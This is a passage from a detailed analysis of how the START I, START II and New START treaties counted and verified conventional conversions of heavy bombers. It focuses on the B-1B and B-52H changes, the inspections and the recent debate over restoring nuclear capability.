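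According to the analysis, these differences "need not be functional". In SALT II terms, they were externally observable differences rather than FRODs, and each type or variant needed only one. A painted band would have met the requirement if satellites could see it. The owner had to record the difference in a memorandum attached to the treaty and show it to the other side's inspectors at an exhibition. The exhibition could last no more than two hours for each aircraft.

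According to the analysis, a label of this kind was meant to help confirm that the owner was basing reoriented bombers separately. If a satellite photographed a marked aircraft at a nuclear base, or an unmarked one at a conventional base, the other government would have a specific question to ask. The label could not show what the bomber could carry, and the negotiators did not need it to. A country that reoriented every bomber of a type did not need to mark any of them, because the shape of the aircraft was enough to show its role.

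The rule on the distance to nuclear stores was harder to check, and START II had no specific verification measures for it. The rule also applied only to bomber weapons, so a country could keep warheads for land-based missiles close to its conventional bombers.

Reorientation also reduced a country's treaty totals less than conversion did. A reoriented bomber would have dropped out of the START II warhead total, but it still counted under START I as one delivery vehicle and one warhead. The 100 reoriented bombers were in addition to the 75 aircraft allowed under the START I cap, so a country could in principle have had 175 bombers in conventional or supporting roles.

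### The right to go back

An owner could return a reoriented bomber to a nuclear role after giving 90 days' notice. The bomber would then count as carrying the number of nuclear weapons it was equipped for, and the owner could not reorient it to a conventional role again. To enforce this ban, START II required a returned bomber to be observably different from any bombers of the same type and variant that had always been nuclear or were currently conventional. The other side might therefore have had to tell three groups of otherwise identical aircraft apart.

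The United States intended to reorient the B-1 to conventional missions but keep the option of returning it to a nuclear role if the B-52H retired. A thorough conversion would have wasted money, since the Air Force might later have had to reverse it.

The 90 days were a legal waiting period, not a measure of how long the change would take. An unmodified bomber could in practice have taken nuclear weapons as soon as ground crews and trained aircrew were available. START II relied on separate basing and the ban on training to make the change slower and easier to notice. That seems reasonable for a bomber that still counted under START I, but it would be a weak basis for leaving an aircraft out of the count. START II never entered into force, so the arrangement was never tested.

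### Counting attachment points or declared loads

The START II negotiators also argued about how many weapons to count for a bomber that stayed nuclear. They had agreed to count the number for which it was "actually equipped", but disagreed about what this meant. The Russian delegation wanted to count attachment points, the devices that hold weapons on the aircraft or its racks, and calculate the largest load that would fit. It also wanted owners to remove attachment points beyond the declared number.

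The American delegation objected that this would greatly overstate what its bombers could realistically carry on a nuclear mission. It proposed that each side declare a number for each type or variant and promise not to exceed it. The Russian side accepted after Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger confirmed in a December 1992 letter that the United States had an "absolute legal and political requirement" to keep to its declared numbers.

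An inspector can count attachment points without having to trust the owner. But an aircraft may have many more points than it can use at once on a long flight, so the count can overstate its working load. The declared number is closer to actual practice, though the owner was responsible for its accuracy, as the U.S. Senate analysis acknowledges. Inspectors could look at the bays and external stations to check that an aircraft was not equipped for more than the declared number. They could not demand access to the rest of the interior, and owners could cover parts that were not subject to inspection, a right meant chiefly to protect the B-2.

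### New START's conversion procedure

New START replaced START I's two nuclear categories with one, the heavy bomber equipped for nuclear armaments, and counted each deployed bomber in it as one warhead. Conversion took a bomber out of that category and so out of the treaty's overall limits, but its owner still had to list it by base in the treaty database. Once the owner had converted or eliminated its last nuclear bomber of a type, the limits no longer applied to that type, although an agreed statement added special checks for the B-1B.

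According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the two presidents had asked for a verification system that was "adapted, simplified, and made less costly to implement". The procedure for converting a bomber reflects this, since the owner could do the work at any declared facility, or wherever the aircraft was, instead of flying it to a special site.

The owner began by notifying the other side that a conversion had started and specifying the procedure. It had three to choose from:

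- modify the weapons bays so that they could not carry nuclear weapons, and modify or remove the external attachments for nuclear weapons and their pylons;
- modify the launcher assemblies, the equipment that holds and releases the weapons, so that they could not carry nuclear weapons;
- use a procedure of its own that made the bomber incapable of employing nuclear weapons.

A country that devised its own conversion procedure could provide the details in a notification as late as five days after work began.

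The owner then exhibited the first converted bomber of each type, regardless of the conversion procedure used. This exhibition established the distinguishing features by which inspectors would recognise later conversions of the same type.

Each converted bomber then spent 30 days at a viewing site, 10 more than under START I. Once the conversion was complete and confirmed, the owner could use the aircraft for any purpose consistent with the treaty.

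Either side could raise questions about a new procedure in the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), the joint body that dealt with carrying out New START. If asked, the bomber's owner had to discuss the procedure there and demonstrate it. The demonstration could consist of descriptions, drawings and photographs, or the two sides could agree to hold it at the aircraft. The owner could keep using the procedure in the meantime. Russia, which later complained about the American conversions, could therefore question a method but not veto it.

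### Declaring the distinguishing features

The treaty database recorded distinguishing features under separate headings for nuclear and non-nuclear bombers, and covered differences between variants as well as in armament. The United States had to list features for the B-52G and B-52H, which inspectors might otherwise have confused, but not for the B-2A, because the B-2 had no other variant.

An owner could describe just one of the two groups of aircraft being distinguished. For the B-1B, the United States was to record only the features of the converted aircraft, and could do so after the exhibition. Any B-1B without those features would still count as nuclear. The B-52G was marked the opposite way, with strakelets only on the aircraft that carried cruise missiles.

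A government can cheat by leaving the mark off if it identifies nuclear bombers, but if it identifies converted bombers, the government has to put it on an aircraft that has not been converted. Inspectors then know which aircraft to examine for the functional change. Marking the converted bombers also makes mistakes safer for the other side, because an aircraft that its analysts cannot identify stays in the count.

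New START also tracked heavy bombers by unique identifiers, which did not depend on appearance. Every heavy bomber had one, and notifications of changes in the database had to include it where applicable. Inspectors could therefore match an airframe to its declaration. This makes it harder for an owner to show the same converted aircraft twice, although an identifier cannot establish that a bomber is incapable of carrying nuclear weapons.

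### What changed between START I and New START

The first of New START's three procedures is worded much like the START I rule. The main change is that "external attachment joints" became "external attachments". A joint is where the pylon fits onto the aircraft, and START I required the owner to remove or modify it. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the broader term let an owner leave the joint alone and modify some other aspect of the attachment. The analysis does not list the aspects that would qualify.

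The new wording made conversion more practical, because an air force that wants to hang conventional missiles from a pylon needs somewhere to attach it. But it also made the evidence somewhat less clear. A joint is part of the structure, and an inspector can easily see whether it is there. Other parts of an attachment may be smaller, less familiar to a foreign inspector and easier to replace.

Under START I, the owner decided how to modify a bay or joint and which differences to declare, but the protocol named the parts of the aircraft it had to change. New START let the owner devise the whole procedure, including which parts to change. It required only that the bomber be incapable of employing nuclear weapons and that the other side be able to confirm it.

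The American government defended the flexibility as a way to use technologies that might appear during the treaty's life. A fixed list of modifications can indeed become outdated, particularly as aircraft depend more on electronics. But "incapable" is a judgement about a whole aircraft. Inspectors only have to check certain joints if the two governments have agreed beforehand that conversion means removing them, whereas if the owner picks the method, inspectors can confirm that it was carried out as described and still doubt that it makes the aircraft incapable.

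The table sets out the main differences for an owner that wanted to use a nuclear bomber for conventional missions.

| | START I conversion | START II reorientation | New START conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical change | Weapons bays and external attachment joints | None to the weapons equipment | Bays and external attachments, launcher assemblies, or the owner's own procedure |
| Difference | Functional, plus an external one if the functional one was internal | Visible to satellites, not necessarily functional | Functional and external differences, visible to satellites or inspectors |
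| Time for inspection after the change | 20 days | None, since there was no conversion | 30 days |
| Limit on numbers | 75, shared with training and former heavy bombers | 100 | Outside the overall limits |
| Return to a nuclear role | The bomber counted again on leaving the workshop if equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles | Once, after 90 days' notice | No minimum time or cost for restoring the capability |

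The Congressional Research Service describes New START's rules on conversion and elimination as "far less demanding" than those of START I. For bombers, this fairly describes the work required, although New START gave inspectors a longer period in which to look at the result.

### Incapable, but not permanently

New START required a converted bomber to be incapable of employing nuclear weapons. It did not require the change to be irreversible or to take a minimum amount of time or money to reverse. START I had similarly required that bays and joints be incapable of carrying the weapons. An inspector at the viewing site checked the aircraft's present condition.

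The negotiators could write a more durable rule when they wanted one, as they did for missile silos in START II. The treaty would have let Russia keep 90 silos built for its largest missile, the SS-18, if it converted them for a smaller missile. Russia would have had to fill the bottom five metres of each silo with concrete and fix a ring near the top, no more than 2.9 metres across, which was too narrow for an SS-18 to pass through. Workers could not have removed the ring without destroying it. American inspectors could have watched the concrete being poured or measured each silo's depth before and after. They could also have made four extra inspections a year of the missiles in these silos and checked that the ring was still there.

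The U.S. Senate analysis says these changes would be "extremely difficult and time-consuming to reverse". It also describes the SS-18's elimination as a matter of great military and political significance, whereas American officials regarded bombers as stabilising. That difference probably explains much of the contrast. Another, practical reason is that a converted silo only has to hold one smaller missile, so concrete and a ring can exclude the larger one by size. A converted bomber still has to carry a wide range of weapons, and crude changes such as filling part of the bay would make it less useful as a conventional aircraft.

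An owner could avoid the problem by giving up the aircraft and eliminating it. New START required only one cut through the airframe, but under START I the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* required the owner to cut off the tail, separate the wings and then cut the remaining fuselage in two where the wings had joined it. The owner could remove the wings by any method, but the cuts through the fuselage had to avoid the assembly joints, as under New START.

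Under START I, a bomber stopped counting as soon as its tail came off. The owner then had 60 days to finish dismantling it in view of satellites, and had to leave the remains in place for another 90 days unless inspectors confirmed the result sooner. New START shortened the 90-day period to 60 days.

Under the treaties, a retired bomber still counted until it was eliminated. By January 1993 the Air Force had withdrawn all of its B-52Gs equipped for long-range cruise missiles, and they were waiting for elimination at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. They no longer had crews or missions, but they still counted under START I because they were intact. Under the START II rules, each would have counted as 12 warheads until the United States eliminated it.

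The United States told Russia that if it ever returned these stored B-52Gs to service, it would hold another exhibition to show their cruise missile equipment. Their return was unlikely, but the promise illustrates why a parked bomber could not be treated like one the Air Force had already cut up, for which no such promise was needed.

START I also allowed each owner to turn up to five bombers into ground trainers by removing at least a third of each wing or the entire vertical stabiliser. Mechanics could still practise on these aircraft, and observers could see that they were unable to fly.

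### What a conversion was worth

A B-52H can carry 20 cruise missiles. If the United States converted one to carry only conventional weapons, the effect on the count depended heavily on the treaty. The START I figures below assume that the bomber was among the first 150 equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The START II figures assume that the United States had declared it at its full load.

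| | START I | START II | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads removed from the count | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Warhead limit | 6,000 | 3,500 | 1,550 |
| Share of the warhead limit | 0.17% | 0.57% | 0.06% |
| Delivery vehicles removed from the count | 1 | No separate limit | 1 |
| Delivery vehicle limit | 1,600 | No separate limit | 700 |
| Share of the delivery vehicle limit | 0.06% | No separate limit | 0.14% |

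Under START I, converting this bomber did more to reduce a country's warhead total than its total of missiles and bombers. Under New START the opposite was true. Converting an aircraft with room for 20 warheads reduced the warhead total no more than removing one warhead from a missile, so it would have been little help to a government that needed to shed warheads. A government with too many missiles and bombers would have gained much more from converting some bombers, since each conversion freed one of 700 places and the aircraft could still fly conventional missions.

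Converting a bomber also had a more lasting effect on the count than sending it for repair. Under New START, a nuclear bomber at a repair facility was "non-deployed", so it temporarily stopped counting toward the 700 and 1,550 limits. It still counted toward a third limit of 800, which covered deployed and non-deployed bombers and missile launchers together. A converted bomber no longer counted toward any of the three. The negotiators added the 800 limit to restrict how many spare launchers and bombers a country could hold ready for a rapid build-up.

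The same arithmetic applies to a failed conversion. If a country declared a B-52H converted but the aircraft could still carry its full load of nuclear cruise missiles, the official warhead total would be too low by one. The country could deliver 20 more nuclear weapons with that aircraft than it had led its rival to expect.

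## The B-1B: blocking the pylons and cutting the wiring

The United States ended the B-1B's nuclear mission in 1994 but did not begin altering the aircraft until November 2007. During those 13 years the Air Force spent no further money maintaining the bomber's nuclear capability, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's fact sheet *B-1B Lancer*. The aircraft still counted as a nuclear bomber under START I because nobody had changed its weapons bays or attachment points.

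Meanwhile the B-1B was flying conventional missions. It first saw combat over Iraq in December 1998. In 1999 six B-1Bs delivered more than 20 per cent of the bombs and missiles in Operation Allied Force, NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. Eight dropped nearly 40 per cent of the coalition's tonnage in the first six months of the war in Afghanistan.

The fact sheet does not explain the delay. START II may have been part of the reason, since it would have let the United States reorient B-1Bs without touching their weapons equipment. Unconverted B-1Bs also used little of the START I limit of 6,000 warheads, because each aircraft counted as only one. New START gave the United States more reason to finish converting them, because each nuclear bomber took up one of 700 places. *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes* (Pawlyk, 2017) reports that the Air Force had 62 B-1Bs in 2017. A nuclear fleet of that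 size would have filled almost 9 per cent of the places.

Mechanics finished converting the last B-1B in March 2011, a month after New START entered into force. The fact sheet states that the B-1 counted as a nuclear bomber until 2007, but this can only be the year individual aircraft began to leave the count. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the American government prepared for the Senate before the treaty took effect, still treats some B-1Bs as nuclear bombers awaiting conversion. The type as a whole could leave the count only once the Air Force had converted every aircraft.

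### The changes to the aircraft

The B-1B could carry nuclear weapons inside its weapons bays or on pylons under the fuselage. It had eight external hard points, the reinforced places where pylons attach, and a movable bulkhead, an internal wall that crews can shift to make one bay longer. Both features were designed for the original nuclear mission. To remove all of this nuclear capability, a conversion had to address both the bays and the hard points.

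Each pylon fitted onto a set of attachment points. Mechanics welded a cylindrical metal sleeve into the rear point of each set, which kept the pylons for air-launched cruise missiles from fitting. The fact sheet does not describe the fit in detail, but the sleeve presumably narrowed an opening that part of the pylon had to enter.

Inside each weapons bay, mechanics removed two cable connectors that only nuclear weapons used. These had carried the pre-arm signal, an electrical command that prepares a nuclear weapon to detonate. Master Sergeant Brian Hudson, who managed the B-1's electronics at Air Force Global Strike Command, told Pawlyk that workers had cut and removed bundles of wire from the bays to prevent arming. He was probably describing the same change.

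Hudson also described a final step that the fact sheet omits, the destruction of the pylons. Without it, the Air Force could have kept nuclear pylons in storage, and the sleeves would have been the only obstacle to using them.

| Change | What it prevented | Who could check it | What undoing it would probably involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeve welded into the rear attachment point | Fitting a cruise missile pylon | An inspector close to the aircraft | Cutting out the sleeve and restoring the fitting |
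| Nuclear connectors removed from the bays | Sending the pre-arm signal to a weapon in the bay | An inspector looking into the bay | Installing new connectors and wiring |
| Pylons destroyed | Reusing the existing pylons | Nobody, from the aircraft alone | Building new pylons |

The last column is an inference from the Air Force's descriptions, which do not include times or costs.

Each of these changes limited what the B-1B could do. Without a pylon, it could not carry a nuclear cruise missile under the aircraft, and a nuclear bomb in the bay was useless without the signal. Together, the changes covered both places where the B-1B could carry a nuclear weapon.

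The sleeve stopped the crew from carrying a missile outside the aircraft, while the missing connectors only stopped them from arming a weapon in the bay. A nuclear bomb might still have fitted in the bays, which can hold 24 conventional bombs of 2,000 pounds each or 24 conventional cruise missiles.

The B-1B conversion began under START I, whose protocol required the bays of a non-nuclear bomber to be incapable of carrying nuclear weapons. The Air Force's public description fits New START better, whose general standard was that the bomber be incapable of "employing" nuclear weapons. A bomber that can carry a nuclear weapon but not arm it meets the New START standard more obviously than the START I one.

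Cutting the wiring had a large practical advantage for the Air Force, because conventional bombs and missiles do not use the nuclear connectors. Filling part of the bay or changing its shape might have satisfied a foreign inspector more quickly, but would have reduced the load of an aircraft valued mainly for how much it can carry.

### The exhibition and the yearly checks

Under Article III(7) of New START, converted B-1Bs had to be distinguishable from nuclear ones, and the type would no longer be counted once no nuclear B-1Bs remained. The First Agreed Statement, in Part Nine of the treaty's protocol, set out how this would work.

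The United States had to hold an exhibition within a year of the treaty's entry into force, by 5 February 2012, to show Russian inspectors the features that distinguished a converted B-1B from a nuclear one. The two sides would record those features there. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* predates the exhibition and does not list the features, but they probably include the sleeves and the missing connectors.

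Any B-1B converted before the exhibition would join the non-nuclear category if it had the recorded features. Any converted later would have to go through New START's ordinary procedure. The Air Force began converting the fleet in 2007 and finished a month after the treaty took effect, so the first rule must have covered most of the aircraft.

START I expired on 5 December 2009 and New START did not enter into force until 14 months later, so in between neither side had a right to inspect the other's bombers. After signing New START in 2010, the two governments agreed to follow its conversion procedures provisionally, but neither yet had to notify the other of a conversion. If mechanics altered a B-1B during those months, Russia could not examine it at the time. The exhibition gave inspectors a standard that they could later apply to such an aircraft.

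Once the whole fleet was conventional, the United States was to notify Russia that the two B-1B bases, Ellsworth in South Dakota and Dyess in Texas, no longer existed for treaty purposes. The aircraft would stay at those bases but, unlike other converted bombers, would drop out of the treaty database.

In exchange, Russia could make one inspection a year at one of the two bases. Its team could choose up to three B-1Bs and check the recorded features to confirm that the aircraft still could not employ nuclear weapons. Inspectors visiting any other air base had no right to examine a B-1B parked there. The agreed statement extended the same arrangement to any other type of bomber that either side converted completely.

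Russia used this right, and by 2017 it was sending ten officials every year to Ellsworth or Dyess, alternating between the two. Kenneth Vantiger, an arms control analyst at Air Force Global Strike Command, told Pawlyk that they came to "confirm that we haven't unconverted them".

Even a sample of three aircraft a year would have made a large secret reconversion risky. Suppose the 62 aircraft of 2017 were divided equally between the bases, and the Air Force had restored ten of them, five at each. A team that chose three of the 31 aircraft at one base at random would have had about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one restored aircraft. With one such inspection a year, the chance of discovery over five years would have been about 94 per cent.

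With a single restored aircraft, the chance was only about 5 per cent a year. The calculation also assumes that all the aircraft were at home, but B-1Bs often deploy overseas, and an owner who wanted to cheat could have sent the restored ones away before the visit. The checks therefore protected Russia much better against the return of a nuclear fleet, which would have changed the strategic balance significantly, than against one or two illicit aircraft, which would not.

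Inspections stopped in March 2020 and did not resume. Russian analysts could still identify a B-1B by its shape in satellite images, and so know that the United States had declared the aircraft conventional. The images could not show whether there was a sleeve in an attachment point on the aircraft's underside or a connector in a closed bay. Without inspections, Russia could not directly check whether the conversion was still in place.

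### Conventional weapons return to the hard points

The conversion had kept nuclear pylons off the B-1B, but the hard points remained. The Air Force began looking for a conventional use for them in 2019, while Russian inspectors were still visiting.

On 28 August of that year, the test wing at Edwards Air Force Base in California showed senior officers a modified B-1B. Casem reported in *Expanded carriage demonstration showcases possible B-1B capability* that crews had moved the bulkhead forward, which lengthened one bay from 180 inches to 269, and had attached a pylon with an inert Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile, a conventional cruise missile, to one of the original hard points. The longer bay held a mock-up of a hypersonic missile, a weapon that travels at more than five times the speed of sound.

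The Air Force said it could use six of the eight hard points. Lieutenant Colonel Dominic Ross, responsible for the B-1B programme at Air Force Global Strike Command, said the aircraft's load could rise from 24 weapons to as many as 40, depending on the design of the pylon. An officer who worked on the test added that a maintenance team could move the bulkhead in a few shifts and then move it back. The conversion had evidently left this part of the original nuclear design in working order.

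A B-1B first flew with a missile on an external pylon on 20 November 2020. The missile stayed attached throughout, and the team was preparing for a later flight to release one. In *Global Power Bomber CTF conducts B-1B external captive carry demonstration* (Casem, 2020), the project's test lead said this would be the first release from an external hard point in more than 30 years.

By then the pandemic had stopped the Russian visits. Russia would probably not have inspected the test aircraft even in a normal year, because the First Agreed Statement let it choose B-1Bs for inspection at only two bases, and Edwards was not one of them.

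Ross said in 2019 that the new capabilities would be "conventional only", so the aircraft would still comply with New START. The Air Force repeated this argument in 2020 and concluded that the B-1B could once again use its hard points and movable bulkhead as long as the weapons were conventional.

This is a persuasive reading of the treaty. New START did not prohibit a converted bomber from having pylons or hard points, or restrict conventional missiles under the fuselage.

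But "conventional only" describes how the Air Force intended to use the pylons, while the treaty's test concerned what the aircraft could do. To apply that test, an inspector would have needed to know how the new pylon fastened to an attachment point that had a sleeve welded into it, which Casem does not explain. If the new pylon fit around the sleeve, the sleeve could stay in place and block the old nuclear pylon. If mechanics removed or altered the sleeve, part of the original conversion was gone, and the case for compliance depended more on the other parts.

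Both Air Force accounts of the conversion describe workers removing cabling from inside the weapons bays, but neither mentions nuclear wiring to the external hard points. The accounts may just be too brief to cover it, or the Air Force may have considered removing any such wiring unnecessary when no pylon could be attached. Once a pylon could be attached again, however, a careful inspector would have wanted to trace the cables leading to it.

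### The Load Adaptable Modular pylon

After the ground demonstration in 2019 and the flight in 2020, Boeing, which now supports the B-1B, developed a pylon for regular use, the Load Adaptable Modular pylon. The B-1B can carry six of them, each holding two 2,000-pound-class weapons or one weapon of more than 5,000 pounds, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing Secures Contract to Equip B-1B Bomber with New Pylons* (2025). Twelve of the lighter weapons on the pylons and 24 in the bays would bring the total to 36, 50 percent more than the aircraft carries now.

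The Air Force asked for just over $50 million in its 2026 budget to begin a pylon programme, according to The War Zone's *B-1B To Finally Get New External Pylons Drastically Expanding Missile Carriage Potential*. The War Zone described the pylons partly as a hedge against delays to the B-21, the bomber due to replace the B-1B.

In May 2026 Boeing announced that the pylon had passed its preliminary design review, where engineers and the customer agree that a basic design is sound enough to develop in detail. A second review, changes to the aircraft and further tests were still to come. According to Boeing's *New B-1 carriage design opens the door to more missions* (2026), the six hard points were "originally intended for external carriage of the Air-Launched Cruise Missile".

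New START had expired three months before the review, so the Air Force no longer had to show Russia that the pylon was compatible with the conversion. The commission where Russia could have asked about it had also ended.

### Whether a pylon was still evidence

Even before the 2020 flight, a pylon under a B-1B did not prove that the aircraft had a nuclear role. Boeing says the hard points have "largely" gone unused since the conversion, but the Air Force used one at the front right to carry a targeting pod, a container of sensors that helps the crew aim conventional weapons. The missile on the 2020 flight hung from the pylon that normally holds this pod.

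Before 2019 the Air Force had no conventional programme that would put a cruise missile on a B-1B pylon, so a photograph of one there would have been a strong reason to suspect that the Air Force had undone the conversion. The new programme provides an innocent explanation for the same photograph.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a Russian analyst starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that a particular B-1B is nuclear-capable again, and expects 90 per cent of restored aircraft to carry weapon pylons. If only 1 per cent of conventional B-1Bs carry them, seeing one should raise the analyst's estimate to

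(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48 per cent.

If 60 per cent of conventional B-1Bs carry weapon pylons, the same sight should raise the estimate only to

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 per cent.

A FROD has to indicate whether an aircraft can perform a particular mission. The pylon no longer does this because conventional aircraft now have it too. An aircraft needs the pylon to carry a missile externally, whether its mission is nuclear or conventional.

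The pylon's design might still provide evidence. The Air Force destroyed the old nuclear pylons, so an unfamiliar type, or a copy of the old one, would warrant an explanation. But telling pylon designs apart takes much finer judgement than noticing whether a pylon is there, and the B-1B's pylons sit under the fuselage, which tends to hide them from above. The new pylon can hold more than 5,000 pounds, so weight would not rule out a nuclear missile either.

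The better evidence always came from inspecting the aircraft up close. An inspector could look for the sleeve, check whether the old pylon still would not fit, and confirm that the nuclear connectors were missing from the bays. The missing connectors remain just as useful as evidence about the bays when the aircraft carries conventional pylons, but those pylons make it more important for an inspector to examine the exterior. By the time the new pylon had passed its first review, Russia had not been able to send an inspector for six years.

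### Undoing the conversion

In 2017 Air Force officials said that the B-1B would never be nuclear-capable again. This reflected policy more than engineering limits. When Pawlyk asked whether restoring the capability was impossible, Vantiger answered that "anything is possible with money and time", but that the government was not looking to do it.

Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst at the Teal Group consultancy, thought that the cost of enabling the aircraft to carry nuclear weapons would be "relatively minimal". He put the cost of improving its defences so that it could fly through defended airspace much higher, at $2 billion to $3 billion or more. The Air Force had cancelled an upgrade to those defences in 2002, after delays and rising costs.

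Aboulafia's estimate suggests that something other than the conversion itself kept the B-1B out of the nuclear force. The estimate also depends on the mission. A bomber that drops bombs has to reach its target, while one that launches cruise missiles can stay much further away and has less need of new defences. External pylons would make launching cruise missiles more practical if the missile, the pylon and the wiring were all suitable.

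In May 2026 a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a study of the "feasibility of restoring nuclear capability" to the B-1B, according to Wolfe (2026), in *Boeing, USAF Conduct Preliminary Design Review of LAM Pylon for B-1B*. The secretary of the Air Force and the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, were to report by December. The proposal did not order the Air Force to change any aircraft.

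The report was to describe the necessary changes to the B-1B's structure, electronics and software, and to say whether the aircraft was compatible with current and planned nuclear bombs and cruise missiles. Much of the rest had little to do with the airframe. The subcommittee's text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, also asked about:

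- certifying aircrews and training maintenance and security staff;
- nuclear safety inspections and the screening of personnel;
- costs over five years, and the time needed to reach initial and full operational capability;
- additional requirements at the bomber bases;
- the remaining service life of the fleet.

This list is a better guide to the difficulty of reconversion than the sleeves and connectors. Mechanics might restore the metal and wiring of one aircraft fairly quickly, but a nuclear force also needs trained people, secure storage and certified procedures. Some of that work, such as construction at a base, would be easier to see by satellite than any change to the bomber. The question about service life is already partly answered. Stassis (2026) reported in September, in *US Air Force to extend service of B-1, B-2 bombers, official says*, that the Air Force plans to keep the B-1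 flying longer than it had intended.

The full committee approved the defence bill by 44 votes to 12 in June (Salem, 2026, *Fiscal ‘27 NDAA passes HASC, heads to House floor*). The bill still included the B-1B study, now as section 151, according to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Senate committee's version had no such study among its provisions on Air Force aircraft, according to the contents list on the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor.

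The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before because they objected to the war in Iran, and that the House had tied its own bill to a disputed measure on voter identification. The B-1B had little to do with either dispute, but the House could not require the study without the Senate's agreement.

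## The B-52H: what was removed and what could be seen

The US Air Force converted every B-1B, so anyone who recognised the type knew its declared role. But it converted only part of the B-52H fleet. All B-52Hs were nuclear-capable until 2015, and afterwards nuclear and conventional-only aircraft with the same airframe flew from the same runways. Russia therefore needed a way to tell individual aircraft apart, as did people in countries American bombers visit if they wanted to know which kind had landed.

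### Forty-two planned, forty-one converted

The first estimates were lower than the final plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Major General William Chambers, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, spoke of about 34 conversions. He also said both parties to the treaty would have to approve the method. New START gave Russia no veto, but the remark suggests the Air Force wanted Russian acceptance before converting the bombers.

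In April 2014 the Obama administration decided to keep 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs. The Air Force would convert 30 other active aircraft and 12 in long-term storage at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force converted the stored aircraft to spare them from destruction under the treaty.

Mechanics at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana finished the first conversion in the summer of 2015, on an aircraft of the 307th Bomb Wing, a reserve unit. Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion* gives the aircraft's serial number as 61-1021, but no B-52H has that number, since the serials run from 60-0001 to 60-0062 and from 61-0001 to 61-0040, according to Scappatura and Tanter's *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (2024), a study for the Nautilus Institute.

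The aircraft was almost certainly 61-0021. The Air Force paints a four-digit number on the nose of each B-52H, consisting of the last digit of the year in the serial number, a zero and the last two digits of the serial number. The nose number of 61-0021 is therefore 1021, and someone seems to have put the year in front of it by mistake, giving 61-1021. Scappatura and Tanter list 61-0021 as a conventional-only aircraft of the 307th Bomb Wing. The mistake is trivial in a press release, but the two governments used these serial numbers as the treaty's unique identifiers, so a notification with the same mistake would have referred to a bomber that did not exist.

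Russian inspectors saw the first converted B-52H at an exhibition on 10 September 2015. The Air Force finished the conversions by 1 March 2017, eleven months before the treaty's limits took effect.

| | Active, conventional-only | Stored, conventional-only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of 2014 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| March 2017 | 29 | 12 | 41 |
| Mid-2024 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The number of conversions was one short of the plan because a B-52H burned on Guam in May 2016 after an aborted take-off. The Air Force still wanted 46 nuclear-capable bombers, so it presumably converted one fewer to make up for the loss. In 2021 it returned a converted aircraft from storage to active service, bringing the number of active conventional-only bombers to 30. It took another out of storage that year and partly dismantled it to make a model for engineering work.

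That last aircraft, 61-0009, explains why only 40 of the 41 remained in the fleet or in restorable storage. Scappatura and Tanter (2026) write in *After New START* that the missing one was lost in an accident, but this does not fit the fleet history in their earlier study. The Air Force converted 41 aircraft instead of 42 because one bomber burned on Guam, so that bomber cannot be one of the 41.

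The active fleet has shrunk since the 2024 study counted 76 aircraft. On 15 June 2026, a B-52 crashed at Edwards Air Force Base in California, killing all eight people on board (Romine, Winkie and colleagues, 2026, *8 crew members killed in B-52 bomber crash*). In 2024, the test squadron at Edwards had three B-52Hs, all nuclear-capable. If the lost aircraft was one of them, the crash reduced the number of nuclear-capable B-52Hs.

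### Changes inside the aircraft

The Air Force has not published a technical description of the conversion. The public details come from a paper that the Russian government sent to Washington in December 2018 to complain that its inspectors could not confirm the result. The War Zone's *What It Will Take To Make The Entire B-52 Fleet Nuclear-Capable* quotes the relevant passage. The purposes in the table are inferences from the names of the parts.

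| Change | Probable purpose |
|---|---|
| Removing the code enabling switch | The crew can no longer send the command that makes a nuclear weapon usable |
| Removing the interconnection box | Breaks the link between the switch and the places where weapons hang |
| Fitting an inhibitor plate | Blocks the place where the switch was |
| Removing cable connectors | Leaves a nuclear weapon with nothing to plug into |
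| Capping wire bundles | Seals the ends of wires that stay in the aircraft |

Scappatura and Tanter quote a slightly different version of the passage, in which the interconnection box also has an inhibitor. They point out that the paper gives only the Russian account. According to The War Zone, that account is consistent with what American experts have said about the conversion.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, similarly described the conversion as largely a question of whether the aircraft has a socket that connects its own equipment to the arming mechanism of a nuclear weapon. The equipment matters too, he wrote, but its absence is harder to verify. An inspector can see that a socket is missing from a particular place, but would have to know everywhere the equipment could be to be sure that it is missing.

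None of the listed changes would stop ground crews from loading a nuclear weapon. The Russian list has no equivalent of the sleeves that kept nuclear pylons off the B-1B, so a converted B-52H could probably still have carried a nuclear cruise missile but not enabled it. That was enough to meet New START's standard.

To keep nuclear cruise missiles off the B-52H mechanically, the Air Force would have had to alter both pylon attachments and the rotary launcher in the bay. The advantage of an electronic change is that removing one switch and one box disables all 20 missile positions at once, if the commands to every missile pass through them.

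The disadvantage is that the changes were small. Capping a bundle of wires only makes sense if the wires are still there, and Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, thinks the wiring is probably still in place. The Air Force put the cost of restoring nuclear capability at $4.5 million, or $150,000 each for 30 aircraft (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*).

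### Keeping the conventional weapons

The conversion preserved the B-52's full conventional capability, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. As on the B-1B, conventional weapons did not use the parts that mechanics removed.

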